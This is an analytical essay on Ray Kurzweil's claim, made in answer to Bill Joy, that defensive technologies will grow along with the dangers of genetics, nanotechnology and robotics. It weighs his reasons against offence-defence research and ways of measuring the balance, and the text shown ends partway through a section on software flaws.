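# Will Defensive Technologies Keep Pace with the Dangers of the Twenty-First Century?

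## What did Kurzweil claim, and what was he answering?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer known for his technology forecasts. Since the early 2000s he has argued that society's defences grow more sophisticated along with the dangers of new technologies. He has also conceded, often in the same passage, that nobody can promise to prevent every misuse. He was answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist who in April 2000 called on humanity to give up some lines of research as too dangerous. They were arguing about genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which Joy abbreviated as GNR. Both men counted artificial intelligence as part of robotics. In this debate, a defensive technology is any tool that prevents, detects, blocks or repairs harm, such as a vaccine or a software patch.

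Kurzweil began charting the pace of technology to time his own products. According to Edge's *The Singularity*, he was the principal developer of the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, and he founded and sold four AI businesses. The charts led him to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) describes as a feedback loop. People use the methods from one stage of technology to build the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. A technology that gets cheaper also attracts more resources, which speeds the growth further. When one method reaches its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles roughly every decade. If the first ten years of the century run at twice the rate of the year 2000, the next ten at four times, and so on, the century adds up to 10 × (2 + 4 +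 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate, close to his own figure of about 20,000.

The law is an extrapolation from past trends, and opinions differ on how well Kurzweil extrapolates. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, while some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). The law covers harmful techniques as well as protective ones, and it gave him no reason to think the dangers were remote. He usually agreed with Joy that they were real. When a Nobel laureate on a panel dismissed Joy's fears, saying self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years of progress at the present rate would take about 25 calendar years.

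### Joy's warning

Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, became alarmed after meeting Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, about a future in which humans merge with robotic technology. After reading it, Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for *Wired*, Joy (2000) explained why he thought GNR posed a different kind of threat from the weapons of the twentieth century.

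A state needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon, and biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to require no large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and people can copy knowledge freely. Individuals and small groups could then cause destruction that had once required a government. He also pointed out that companies were developing these technologies for profit, so an inspector would find no clear line between commercial and military work.

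Self-replication made the prospect worse. A self-replicating virus, program or machine makes copies that can make further copies, so a small release can become a large one. Thirty doublings turn one copy into about a billion. Joy observed that a bomb, by contrast, goes off only once. He called the combination of easily obtained knowledge and self-copying products "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

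In genetics, Joy feared an engineered plague like the one a grieving molecular biologist releases in a Frank Herbert novel. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", a scenario from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler in which tiny replicating machines spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Neither disaster requires anyone to intend harm. Joy thought gray goo could follow from a simple laboratory accident, and he also feared that intelligent robots might displace people without anybody intending it. Misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to do harm, was therefore only part of his worry, but Kurzweil later worded his concession in terms of misuse alone.

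Joy considered defence and rejected it. His first example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local systems might stop all but a few percent of missiles at vast expense, but that a national umbrella was "nonsense". His second was Drexler's proposal for a protective system of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He then rejected shields against genetics and robotics too, arguing that they would not be ready in time and that building them would create dangers at least as great as those they were meant to prevent. This last argument is the least developed part of the essay. Joy gave it two sentences and did not ask whether vaccines or drugs,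 which carry no obvious risk of attacking the biosphere, might fare better than a nanotechnological shield.

Having ruled out defence, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic course. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, on the reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that verifying a similar renunciation across commercial industries would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

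Near the end, Kurzweil reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil himself gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Taken literally, his estimate allows for failure being almost as likely as success.

### The two halves of the claim

Kurzweil came to answer Joy with a short passage that he reused many times. One version appears in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (Kurzweil, 2004), dated 18 February 2004, which he wrote for an online debate about a report on biotechnology from the US president's bioethics council. He complained that calls for broad relinquishment depict future dangers "as if they were released on today's unprepared world". He argued that the "sophistication and power" of defensive technologies, and of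 the knowledge behind them, "will grow along with the dangers". Two sentences later, he qualified this: "The story of the 21st century has not yet been written", and so "we cannot say with assurance" that humanity will avoid all misuse.

The first half of Kurzweil's claim is a prediction about a trend. An attacker in 2030 will face the medicine of 2030, so we can't conclude that medicine will lose by comparing the pathogens of 2030 with the medicine of 2000. This point about method is sound whatever one thinks of Kurzweil's forecasts, but it does not by itself establish that the medicine of 2030 will be good enough. Defenses could "grow along with" the dangers and still be far behind them.

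The second half is an admission about the outcome, and it can be true whether or not the prediction is. Defences could improve every year for a century and still let through one attack that kills millions. They could also fall steadily behind, and the century would still end well if, by luck, nobody with the means wanted a massacre. So neither a single disaster nor a quiet decade would show whether the forecast about the trend was right.

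Taken literally, the admission is also rather weak. Hardly anyone expects humanity to avoid *all* misuse of a technology, and Kurzweil had told an audience in 2001 that "these technologies will be abused". Joy asked whether one abuse could be large enough to end everything else, and the sentence about the unwritten century contains no estimate of how likely that is.

The phrase "will grow" is harder to interpret. Kurzweil was probably predicting that defences would grow because people would work on them, as he thought they would once the threat was serious. The phrase alone reads like a forecast of what happens anyway, but a paragraph later he called the situation "quite clearly a race" and asked society to make defensive technologies its highest priority, so as to keep them "one or more steps ahead of destructive misuse". He would not have needed to ask if defences were certain to keep up.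 This makes the claim more modest than it sounds when the first half is quoted alone. It also sets a higher bar, because he wanted defences to stay ahead of the dangers, and defences that only grow in step with them may never get ahead.

### How the passage changed

Kurzweil's first published reply to Joy, *Promise + Peril*, appeared in *Interactive Week* in October 2000. He did not yet predict that defences would grow along with the dangers, and he closed by acknowledging that the story of the century was unwritten. He offered computer viruses as a "test case" from which to take "a small measure of comfort". He also accepted relinquishment at a "fine-grained" level, meaning that researchers would give up narrow, specially dangerous designs, such as machines able to replicate in the natural environment, but continue work in the rest of the field.

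He ended a letter to the magazine *Technology Review* on the same note. *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* contains the letter and a reply by Michael Dertouzos of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science. Dertouzos also opposed relinquishment, but he did not believe that we can conclude much about human affairs from exponential curves. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about constant over time. That is a reason to doubt that technology makes people worse, but it does little to answer Joy, who was worried about how much harm each evil person would be able to do.

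Kurzweil debated Joy at Washington National Cathedral in November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, and in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?* (2001) he predicted that "the defense will evolve along with the offense." He disputed Joy's view that defence is necessarily the weaker side, but said only that "the reality is more complex". In a discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said this had already happened with software, where protective systems "have kept pace with the dangers". A reader can check that claim against a record, but his prediction about GNR extends it to fields that had hardly any record to check in 2002.

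On 9 April 2003 Kurzweil took the argument to Congress, as a witness before the House Committee on Science, which was considering a bill on nanotechnology research (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). He submitted a spoken and a written version, and published both as *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The spoken version contains only the prediction, but the written version, ten months before the 2004 statement, has both halves and includes the warning that defences must stay "one or more steps ahead".

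Kurzweil's written testimony is the most candid of the early texts. He wrote that defenders had stayed a step ahead in software, but "we cannot have the same confidence with regard to the abuse of biotechnology", because regulation slows the people who develop medicines but not terrorists. He was telling Congress that defenders might not stay ahead in biotechnology, which he called the most immediate danger. He thought the safety guidelines being discussed for nanotechnology were likely to prevent accidental releases, but he was less hopeful about intentional ones, since a determined opponent could find ways around each layer of protection. He regarded deliberate attack as the harder problem, which helps explain why his admission about biotechnology concerns misuse.

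An essay for the business magazine *CIO* repeated the passage that autumn. The excerpts in Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) include the prediction and a new, blunter line: "This is a race, and there is no alternative." A longer text, which a blogger reposted as *Ray Kurzweil on the Promise and Peril of Technology* (2015), contains the same sentences, the admission, and a remark that the battle against software viruses "is not over and never will be". There Kurzweil called greater investment in defensive technologies "by far the most important" way to combat abuse.

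Kurzweil's statement of February 2004 mostly condenses the testimony, and the cuts make it sound more certain. It omits the sentence about lacking confidence in biotechnology. In April 2003 he had written that the means to create a pathogen more dangerous than nuclear weapons "will soon exist" in a routine college laboratory. In the 2004 text he wrote that they already exist, and he did not explain what had changed. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a chapter on the subject, which includes sections on fine-grained relinquishment and on protection from "unfriendly" AI, and ends with a programme for GNR defence.

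Nearly two decades later he returned to the theme in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which *Time* magazine excerpted in June 2024. In the excerpt, *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) recommended that people be "cautiously optimistic". AI is creating new technical threats, he wrote, and "will also radically enhance our ability to deal with those threats". This is his old prediction with AI in place of nanotechnology. He now put more emphasis on the problem that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can protect or harm. An AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack, for example, could also be used to launch an offensive. He repeated his earlier admission in a softer form: "We are not doomed to failure in controlling these perils." In November 2026 Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) included him among six figures with views on the largest questions about AI.

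The biggest change from the early texts to the *Time* excerpt is in the remedy Kurzweil proposed. In 2003 he put investment in defensive technologies first. In 2024 he wrote that the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve "our human governance and social institutions". His chief example of success was avoiding nuclear war, which he credited to humanity's wisdom in refraining from using the weapons rather than to any defensive technology. His opposition to broad restrictions on research hardly changed, and he still thought it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability usefully. He also did not make his optimism more exact, since neither the 2004 statement nor the 2024 excerpt gives a probability to compare with the "better than even chance" that Joy reported in 2000.

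## Do his reasons for expecting defence to grow with danger hold?

Between 2002 and 2006 Kurzweil gave five general reasons for his forecast, but never all in one place. They are spread across a discussion, testimony, an essay, a book and several talks. He used most of them to argue against relinquishment, and a reason can show that banning research would backfire without showing that defences will keep up. None of the five depends on the details of genetics or nanotechnology, so a reader can weigh them before looking at any particular danger.

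### The unprepared world

Kurzweil's complaint about "today's unprepared world" assumes that a future danger will arrive in a world with protective tools that the present one lacks. In his testimony to Congress, he paired gray goo, a mass of destructive nanobots, with "blue goo", police nanobots that would hunt them. He added that people two centuries ago would have thought it mad to run today's risks.

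Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a modern version of the argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a race to build AI ends with everyone dead. Buterin pointed out that even in its pessimistic version, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He thought an engineered disease was far from certain to kill everyone if the defenders had the new technology as well as the attacker. He agreed that many of his countermeasures could not realistically be deployed quickly in the present world, but the scenario assumes much more advanced technology.

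He is right that some disaster stories are inconsistent. His argument is weaker as a forecast, because a society can know how to build a defence without having it in place. For example, a society that can cure cancer may still not have installed air filters in its schools.

Kurzweil saw part of the difficulty. He told Congress that it was too early to develop specific defences against nanotechnology because engineers had only a general idea of what they would be defending against. Two years later, *The Singularity Is Near* included an imagined dialogue about nanobots that destroy the living world in ninety minutes, in which Kurzweil wrote that people could not wait for the ninety minutes to begin before thinking about an immune system. Together, these remarks imply that work has to start after the danger is clear enough to design against and finish before somebody releases it. The argument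 about the unprepared world does not show that the time between those points will be long enough, or that anyone will use it.

### Knowledge that serves both sides

According to Kurzweil, people who want to cure a disease and people who want to spread one need much the same knowledge. A broad ban would take that knowledge from responsible scientists, while those who want to spread disease kept working in secret. Defenders therefore do better when knowledge is open. He said computer viruses had been kept under control because responsible programmers could easily learn how they work. He went further in a July 2005 lecture, *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), saying that virus writers had "equal access to the tools of creation" and that the system still worked extremely well.

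This is a fairly strong case against relinquishment, provided that a ban would leave the dangerous people with the knowledge. It gives much less support to the forecast, because if both sides have equal access, access cannot explain why one of them should win. His 2024 point about dual-use AI follows from the same premise.

The outcome then depends on how quickly each side can use what both know, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier thought attackers had the advantage. *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (Schneier, 2012) gives the example of a bank robber who buys a motorcar at the end of the horse-and-buggy era. The robber can use it to get away at once. The police department has to decide that it needs a car, find the budget, choose a model, buy it and train its officers, and if only one town does all this, the robber can move to the next. Defenders also have to guard against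 every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one way through. A more complicated system has more ways through, and the attacker gets to try each new one first.

Schneier allowed for exceptions. Fingerprinting helped the police to identify suspects and gave criminals nothing. Car immobilisers and house alarms are similar. Two-way radio helped both sides but helped the police more. These cases show that attackers do not have to gain more from every advance, and that the outcome depends on the particular technology. A general principle about shared knowledge therefore cannot determine who gains more.

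Spreading expertise may even help attackers more than defenders, because attackers start with less of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that widespread AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for "rogue actors to cause catastrophe". A government laboratory would also gain from these systems, but it already employs virologists, whereas a lone attacker usually has none.

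### A bigger threat, a bigger response

Kurzweil observed in 2002 that people are fairly relaxed about computer viruses because most of them destroy only files, yet he thought society had still kept them under control. He expected the effort against engineered pathogens that could kill people to be "hundreds of times more intense", and he concluded in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* that "We're likely to do even better." His argument depends on three premises: effort rises with the stakes, more effort brings more protection, and few people will want to make something lethal. In support of the third, he suggested in his 2005 book that most virus authors would never release a virus they expected to kill people.

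*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on the greaterwrong.com forum, supports the general idea by comparing fears that new weapons will overwhelm defence to the "peak oil" forecasts of the early 2000s. Those forecasts predicted that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look harder for more. A shortage of security might correct itself in a similar way.

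The comparison is useful partly because it reveals a difference. A company that finds more oil can sell it, but a government that prevents an epidemic has nothing to sell, and the people it saved will never know they were saved. Such protection is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they helped pay for it. A country that monitors new diseases also protects its neighbours, so each neighbour has some reason to let another country pay. Economists expect such goods to receive too little money, and a larger danger does not remove the temptation to let others pay.

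Kurzweil's own remarks about biotechnology suggest that defence had already failed to keep pace with the danger. He thought engineered viruses could destroy humanity, so on his theory the response should have been enormous. In November 2005, in a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), he called President Bush's $7 billion programme a good start but "too small by a factor of 10". His book of the same year reports that public health authorities had proposed random blood monitoring for unknown pathogens for many years without getting adequate funding. In the July lecture he described a system for producing antiviral drugs rapidly, said it was possible with existing technology, and added that "nobody is organizing that".

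Kurzweil asked for tens of billions of dollars a year, less than one percent of the economy. One can read this request as a reply to the objection, since he was trying to bring about the response he predicted. But if the response needed his advocacy, it did not follow from the stakes alone. His best example of a serious response, the American reaction to September 11, came only after the attack.

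Most security operates "after the fact", as Schneier (2013) explained in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*. Societies let people own baseball bats and arrest those who use them in a riot, which works as long as society can survive the riot. Vice's *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm* describes a similar division in engineering. Makers of aircraft and drugs do slow, expensive work beforehand because mistakes can do so much harm, whereas software companies release early and fix flaws as people discover them. Kurzweil expected protection against nanotechnology to develop as it does in software, through "incremental responses to each new challenge", even if nobody planned it. Such responses might work well against a threat that grows by small steps, but they require society to survive the first serious attack so that it can improve its defences.

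The premise about willingness is also weakened by who remains willing. Most people would refuse to release a deadly pathogen, which must lower the number of attempts, but those who would do it are the ones who want mass death, and some of them will not care about surviving. Kurzweil conceded in the book that much existing thinking about security, from local policing to nuclear deterrence, assumes opponents who want to live.

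### The balance of people and money

Kurzweil makes his most substantial argument in the *CIO* essay of October 2003. The reposted text, *Ray Kurzweil on the Promise and Peril of Technology*, ends with the same lines that a reader quoted that month in BoingBoing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003). Kurzweil conceded that attack may well be easier and cheaper than defence, citing September 11, when a handful of men with box cutters killed thousands of people and did tens of billions of dollars of damage. He would have accepted the pessimists' conclusion if the two sides had equal resources.

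He thought defenders clearly had far more resources than attackers. Tens of thousands of researchers were advancing biotechnology, while the number on the destructive side was "lower by a factor of thousands". Governments had also spent far more on fighting terrorism than terrorists had spent on it. He believed this was why attacks like September 11 had not become regular events, and he counted the long absence of nuclear attacks after 1945 as another example. He concluded that the "overwhelming balance of resources" offsets the natural advantage of destructive technologies.

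If stopping an attack takes *k* times the resources needed to mount one, defenders need more than *k* times the attackers' resources. Kurzweil estimated that defenders have thousands of times the attackers' resources, but he gave no estimate of *k*, so we can't tell whether that is enough.

The resource ratio also overstates the defenders' advantage, because most biotechnology researchers do not work on defence. Someone who breeds better wheat or studies how cells age is on the constructive side, but is not protecting anyone from an engineered plague. Suppose a field has 50,000 researchers and 25 people who would misuse it, a ratio of 2,000 to one. If one researcher in a hundred works on defence, there are 500 defenders, and the ratio falls to 20 to one. Some of the other 49,500 may be helping attackers as well as defenders, since both can read their published results.

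Kurzweil's usual examples provide a partial answer. Scientists studied RNA interference, which turns genes off with small fragments of RNA, for many purposes, and he hoped it would also stop viruses. General research does give defenders tools to draw on. But someone then has to turn a tool into a drug, produce it in quantity and have it ready, and Kurzweil complained that this work lacked organisers.

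The defenders' advantage shrinks again because, as Schneier points out, they must guard every route. In the same illustration, defenders who outnumber attackers by 20 to one and spread themselves evenly over 40 possible routes have half the attackers' strength on each route. Real defenders can do better by watching the likely routes and building protections that cover many routes at once. *Core Collapse*, the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 model of attack and defence with AI, concludes that attackers have the structural advantage and that the defender's best option is to strengthen security boundaries, which makes each attack more complicated. The model is conceptual, and nobody can directly measure its variables, so it helps to show how *k* might change but cannot supply a value for it.

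Even a correct and favourable ratio would mostly measure how often attacks succeed, while expected harm also depends on their size. Suppose defenders stop a hundred attacks that would each have killed 3,000 people, and miss one that kills 30 million. They have stopped 99 percent of the attacks and prevented 300,000 deaths, but the attack they missed killed a hundred times that many people. A comment on the LessWrong essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* makes the same objection to arguments from long stability: "A big enough swing still wipes us out."

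The quiet that Kurzweil pointed to has several possible explanations. He attributed it to the resources on the protective side. Schneier agreed that society mostly wins, but he thought this was because attackers "simply can't do enough damage" to destroy the social system. Perhaps, too, very few people want to carry out a massacre. In 2003 these explanations fitted the record about equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. If resources produced the quiet, it should last as long as they do. If Schneier was right, it will end when small groups can do much more damage, which is the change that Joy feared. Which of these two explanations is right is probably the central disagreement about the resource argument, and the record can't settle it until attackers have that capacity.

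Schneier argued that as destruction becomes easier and the connected population grows, it becomes nearly certain that somebody will attempt it, and having more well-meaning people does not cancel out the one who isn't. But his argument also assumes, without proof, that protection against an individual attacker will not improve fast enough to offset the attacker's growing power, which is the question at issue.

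### Targets that are hard to destroy

Kurzweil's remaining reason is that technology is moving from centralised to distributed forms, which he argued will make civilisation harder to disrupt. Cities, nuclear power stations and gas tankers concentrate people or energy in one place, so a single strike can do great harm. The internet spreads its work over many machines, and when one fails, information travels by another path. He expected small fuel cells and solar panels to replace large power plants, and people to leave crowded cities and meet in virtual reality.

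His reasoning holds for attacks on a particular place. A bomb that could black out a region by destroying one large power plant would do little to a million rooftop solar panels. But the trend toward decentralization is less certain than he made it sound, because the share of people living in cities has kept rising since 2005.

The argument for distributed systems may fail altogether against anything that copies itself, because a self-replicating danger travels along the connections that hold such a system together. Humanity is about as distributed as a target can be, with billions of people who function independently, yet influenza reaches nearly every country each year. A million solar panels that run the same software share the same flaws. Protection would require some variety in design or the ability to cut connections quickly, and spreading things out guarantees neither.

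Kurzweil largely conceded this himself when talking about war. In an interview that the science writer Philip Ball (2005) reported in *Robot wars*, he said that decentralised infrastructure would make suicide bombers "less of an issue", but that a bioterrorist's engineered virus would still bring new dangers. His argument is therefore weakest against self-copying dangers, the ones he and Joy feared most. He also passed over a drawback of decentralisation, which is that inspectors can no longer monitor production by watching a few large facilities.

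Distribution may still help a society to recover. Schneier's remedy was resilience, meaning systems that survive unexpected and devastating attacks, and he noted that the United States had survived the destruction Hurricane Katrina caused in New Orleans. He doubted that resilience would provide more than additional time.

### "Along with" and "as fast as"

Even if all five reasons were sound, defences could grow and still fall further behind. If danger doubles every year and protection every two years, after ten years danger will have multiplied by 1,024 and protection by 32.

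In a subtler case, defence matches every advance of the danger after a delay. Kurzweil seems to have allowed for this in *The Singularity Is Near*. He added, in brackets, "or at least no more than a quick step behind" to his usual call for defences to stay ahead. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the danger and the defence are advancing.

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a single number measures a danger's capability, and today's defence can handle the danger as it was two years ago. If capability doubles every *D* years and defence trails by *L* years (here, two), the danger is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*.

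| Capability doubles every | Gap with a fixed two-year lag | Lag that would hold the gap at 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.15 | 2 years |
| 3 years | 1.59 | about 7 months |
| 2 years | 2 | about 5 months |
| 1 year | 4 | about 10 weeks |

With slow progress, a two-year delay leaves defenders about 15 percent short. If capability doubles every year, the same delay leaves them facing something four times as capable as what they prepared for. The defenders in the last row work as hard and respond as quickly as those in the first, but the danger grows faster.

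This is awkward for Kurzweil because his own argument assumes fast progress. He told Congress that information technologies generally double in capability and price-performance every year. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the price-performance of computing took three years to double in 1900, two years in the middle of the century and one year by 2005. If dangers followed the same path and defence stayed two years behind, the ratio of danger to defence would have grown from 1.59 to 2 and then to 4. Schneier expressed a similar view in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012* (2012). He said that the time of the greatest technology also has "the greatest security gap", because attackers move first and can buy what they need sooner.

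The result is weaker if progress slows, because a fixed lag then becomes less dangerous. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess calculated what happens if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting from 14 years. After fifteen rounds, in less than thirty years, a doubling takes about eight hours, which Bess considered absurd. Real exponential processes, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, stop when they exhaust their fuel or blow it apart. But this objection doesn't much help a defender of Kurzweil, because Kurzweil's optimism about future defences rests on the same acceleration.

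The better reply is that the lag can shrink too. Kurzweil pointed out that scientists took 15 years to sequence the genome of HIV but only 31 days to sequence that of SARS, more than 170 times as fast. Defence would gain on the danger if every part of the response sped up like that, but the parts do not all speed up together. In Schneier's story of the police car, better engines do not speed up the budget meeting, and Kurzweil himself worried that drug regulation would slow the defenders.

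Another illustrative response takes 24 months, with scientists spending 18 months on design and governments spending six on approval and delivery. Making design ten times as fast would cut the total to just under eight months. Even with instant design, the response would take six months, which means a gap of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year. To return to the slow world's gap of 1.15, governments would have to approve and deliver the defence in about ten weeks.

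## What would count as keeping pace, and how could it be measured?

The table of lags put the danger and the defence on a single scale, but nobody has such a scale for real dangers, and Kurzweil did not offer one. More sophisticated defences also do not by themselves make anyone safer. A better standard is expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Defences keep pace with a danger if its expected harm does not rise as the danger grows more capable.

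Nobody can observe a probability directly, least of all for an event that has never happened, so researchers rely on indirect measures. A common one comes from the study of war.

### The balance between attack and defence

Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, credit Robert Jervis with the founding article, published in 1978. Jervis considered how much each side gets for its money and how much a side gains by moving first. He argued that when attack is easy, states have more reason to fear one another and to strike pre-emptively. Twenty years later, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann treated the advantage of moving first separately and defined the balance as what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent.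 If it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one.

In Kurzweil's argument from resources, the unknown *k* is the amount a defender must spend divided by the amount an attacker spends. This is the inverse of the balance, so a balance of three to one makes *k* one third.

Even experts can misjudge the ratio badly. European governments had machine guns and barbed wire before 1914, but by a common account they failed to see how much these weapons favoured the defender.

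A technology may also have no single balance between offence and defence. Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of science and technology, argued in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that in computer security the balance depends on how well each organisation manages complicated systems and on how complicated its goals are. Slayton thought defences had mostly failed because of poor management. On this view, two companies running the same software face different balances if one updates it promptly and the other neglects it.

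Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The attackers had to know how engineers ran the centrifuges, and engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person, so they needed human spies as well as programmers. They probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, against tens of millions for the defenders, and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. But Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, pointed out that both sides valued the programme at something like $10 billion a year. Neither side was therefore likely to be thinking mainly about cost, and an unfavourable cost ratio does little to stop an attacker who wants something badly enough.

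The reviewer, Brandon Valeriano, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserves study because many states want to do the same thing. That justifies studying it, but one case can't show that physical sabotage usually costs more than defence. Slayton is more persuasive on how hard the costs are to measure. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, and an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise said the staff did not count attempts because counting would distract the participants. Long work on a single well-documented attack produced only order-of-magnitude estimates. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

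### Four measures that can disagree

Besides relative cost, an observer could measure the time from a new threat to a working countermeasure, the harm people suffer, or the size of the worst plausible event. These measures often change together, but they can diverge.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* shows that a shift in favour of attackers need not increase harm. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because in that case they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but short, and the states lose less overall. This result depends on wars ending once somebody wins, so it doesn't extend to an engineered virus.

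Defensive spending is also ambiguous because Lohn notes that some analysts take high spending as a sign that attackers have the advantage, while Kurzweil took the same kind of fact as grounds for confidence. Both could be right if attacks are cheap and defenders can afford to spend more than attackers. In that case few attacks succeed, but the public pays for defense in taxes and puts up with inconvenience, such as Lohn's example of the frustration of remembering thirty passwords. Counting only the damage from attacks would miss these burdens.

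Response time can improve while harm gets worse. If a self-copying threat doubles every week and a countermeasure arrives after 20 weeks, one copy has become about a million. If a later threat doubles every three days and the countermeasure arrives after ten weeks, the defenders have halved their response time but face about ten million copies.

The record of harm can also improve while expected harm rises. For example, a technology might kill 1,000 people a year through ordinary misuse. Better protection then cuts this to 500, but the technology also gains a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. That chance adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the expected total rises from 1,000 to 10,500. The catastrophe would very probably not happen in the next twenty years, though, so the statistics for that period would show only that deaths had halved.

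Kurzweil's phrase "one or more steps ahead" suggests measuring time, while his argument about resources suggests measuring cost. But his forecast is reassuring only if expected harm does not rise, and most of the expected harm from the dangers he debated with Joy probably comes from rare, very large events. Testing the forecast therefore requires measuring both the harm actually suffered and the worst plausible event, weighted by its probability. Cost and response time are still worth tracking because they can be measured before a disaster and help explain why harm is rising or falling.

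Anyone measuring harm must also choose between a total and a rate. If online trade grows tenfold and online theft grows fivefold, the total loss has risen but the loss per dollar of trade has halved. For ordinary crime, the rate seems a fairer test of Kurzweil's forecast, which was about the quality of protection and not the size of the economy. For an event that could kill nearly everyone, only the total matters.

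### What happens when both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, showed that a "three to one" balance between attack and defence need not hold as investment grows. Even if $3 million of forces can defeat $1 million of defences, $6 million may not defeat $2 million. They wrote the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*, and asked what happens when both increase in proportion. Kurzweil expected both the dangers and the defences to grow, so his forecast depends on the answer.

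Extending a wall from half a border to the whole border doubles its cost but far more than doubles its protection, because attackers can no longer go around it. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern frontier but, partly because of the cost, did not extend it along the Belgian border. The German army exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both it and Germany had spent twice as much.

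In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, equal growth in both sides' forces first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. The attacker can strike at any of ten points and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. At most one unit of force fits at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. With one unit on each side, the attacker meets a tenth of a unit, loses two tenths and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because half a unit now guards every point and the attacker can't bring more than one unit against it.

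They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. A fully defended point must withstand attack, and defenders must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Until then, attackers must be able to find weaker points. The attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and only then.

Missile defence probably does not meet the condition about covering every point. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, then on average one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and a hundred get through when a thousand face a thousand. A ship's defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Joy quoted a remark by Clarke that raises the same problem, about missile shields that stop all but a few percent.

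Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result doesn't show that defence eventually wins against every danger. For each one, we have to ask whether defenders could ever cover all the routes of attack.

### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these.

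| Chance of finding each flaw | Found by each side | Found by both | Attacker alone | Usable if defenders repair half their finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 | 50 |

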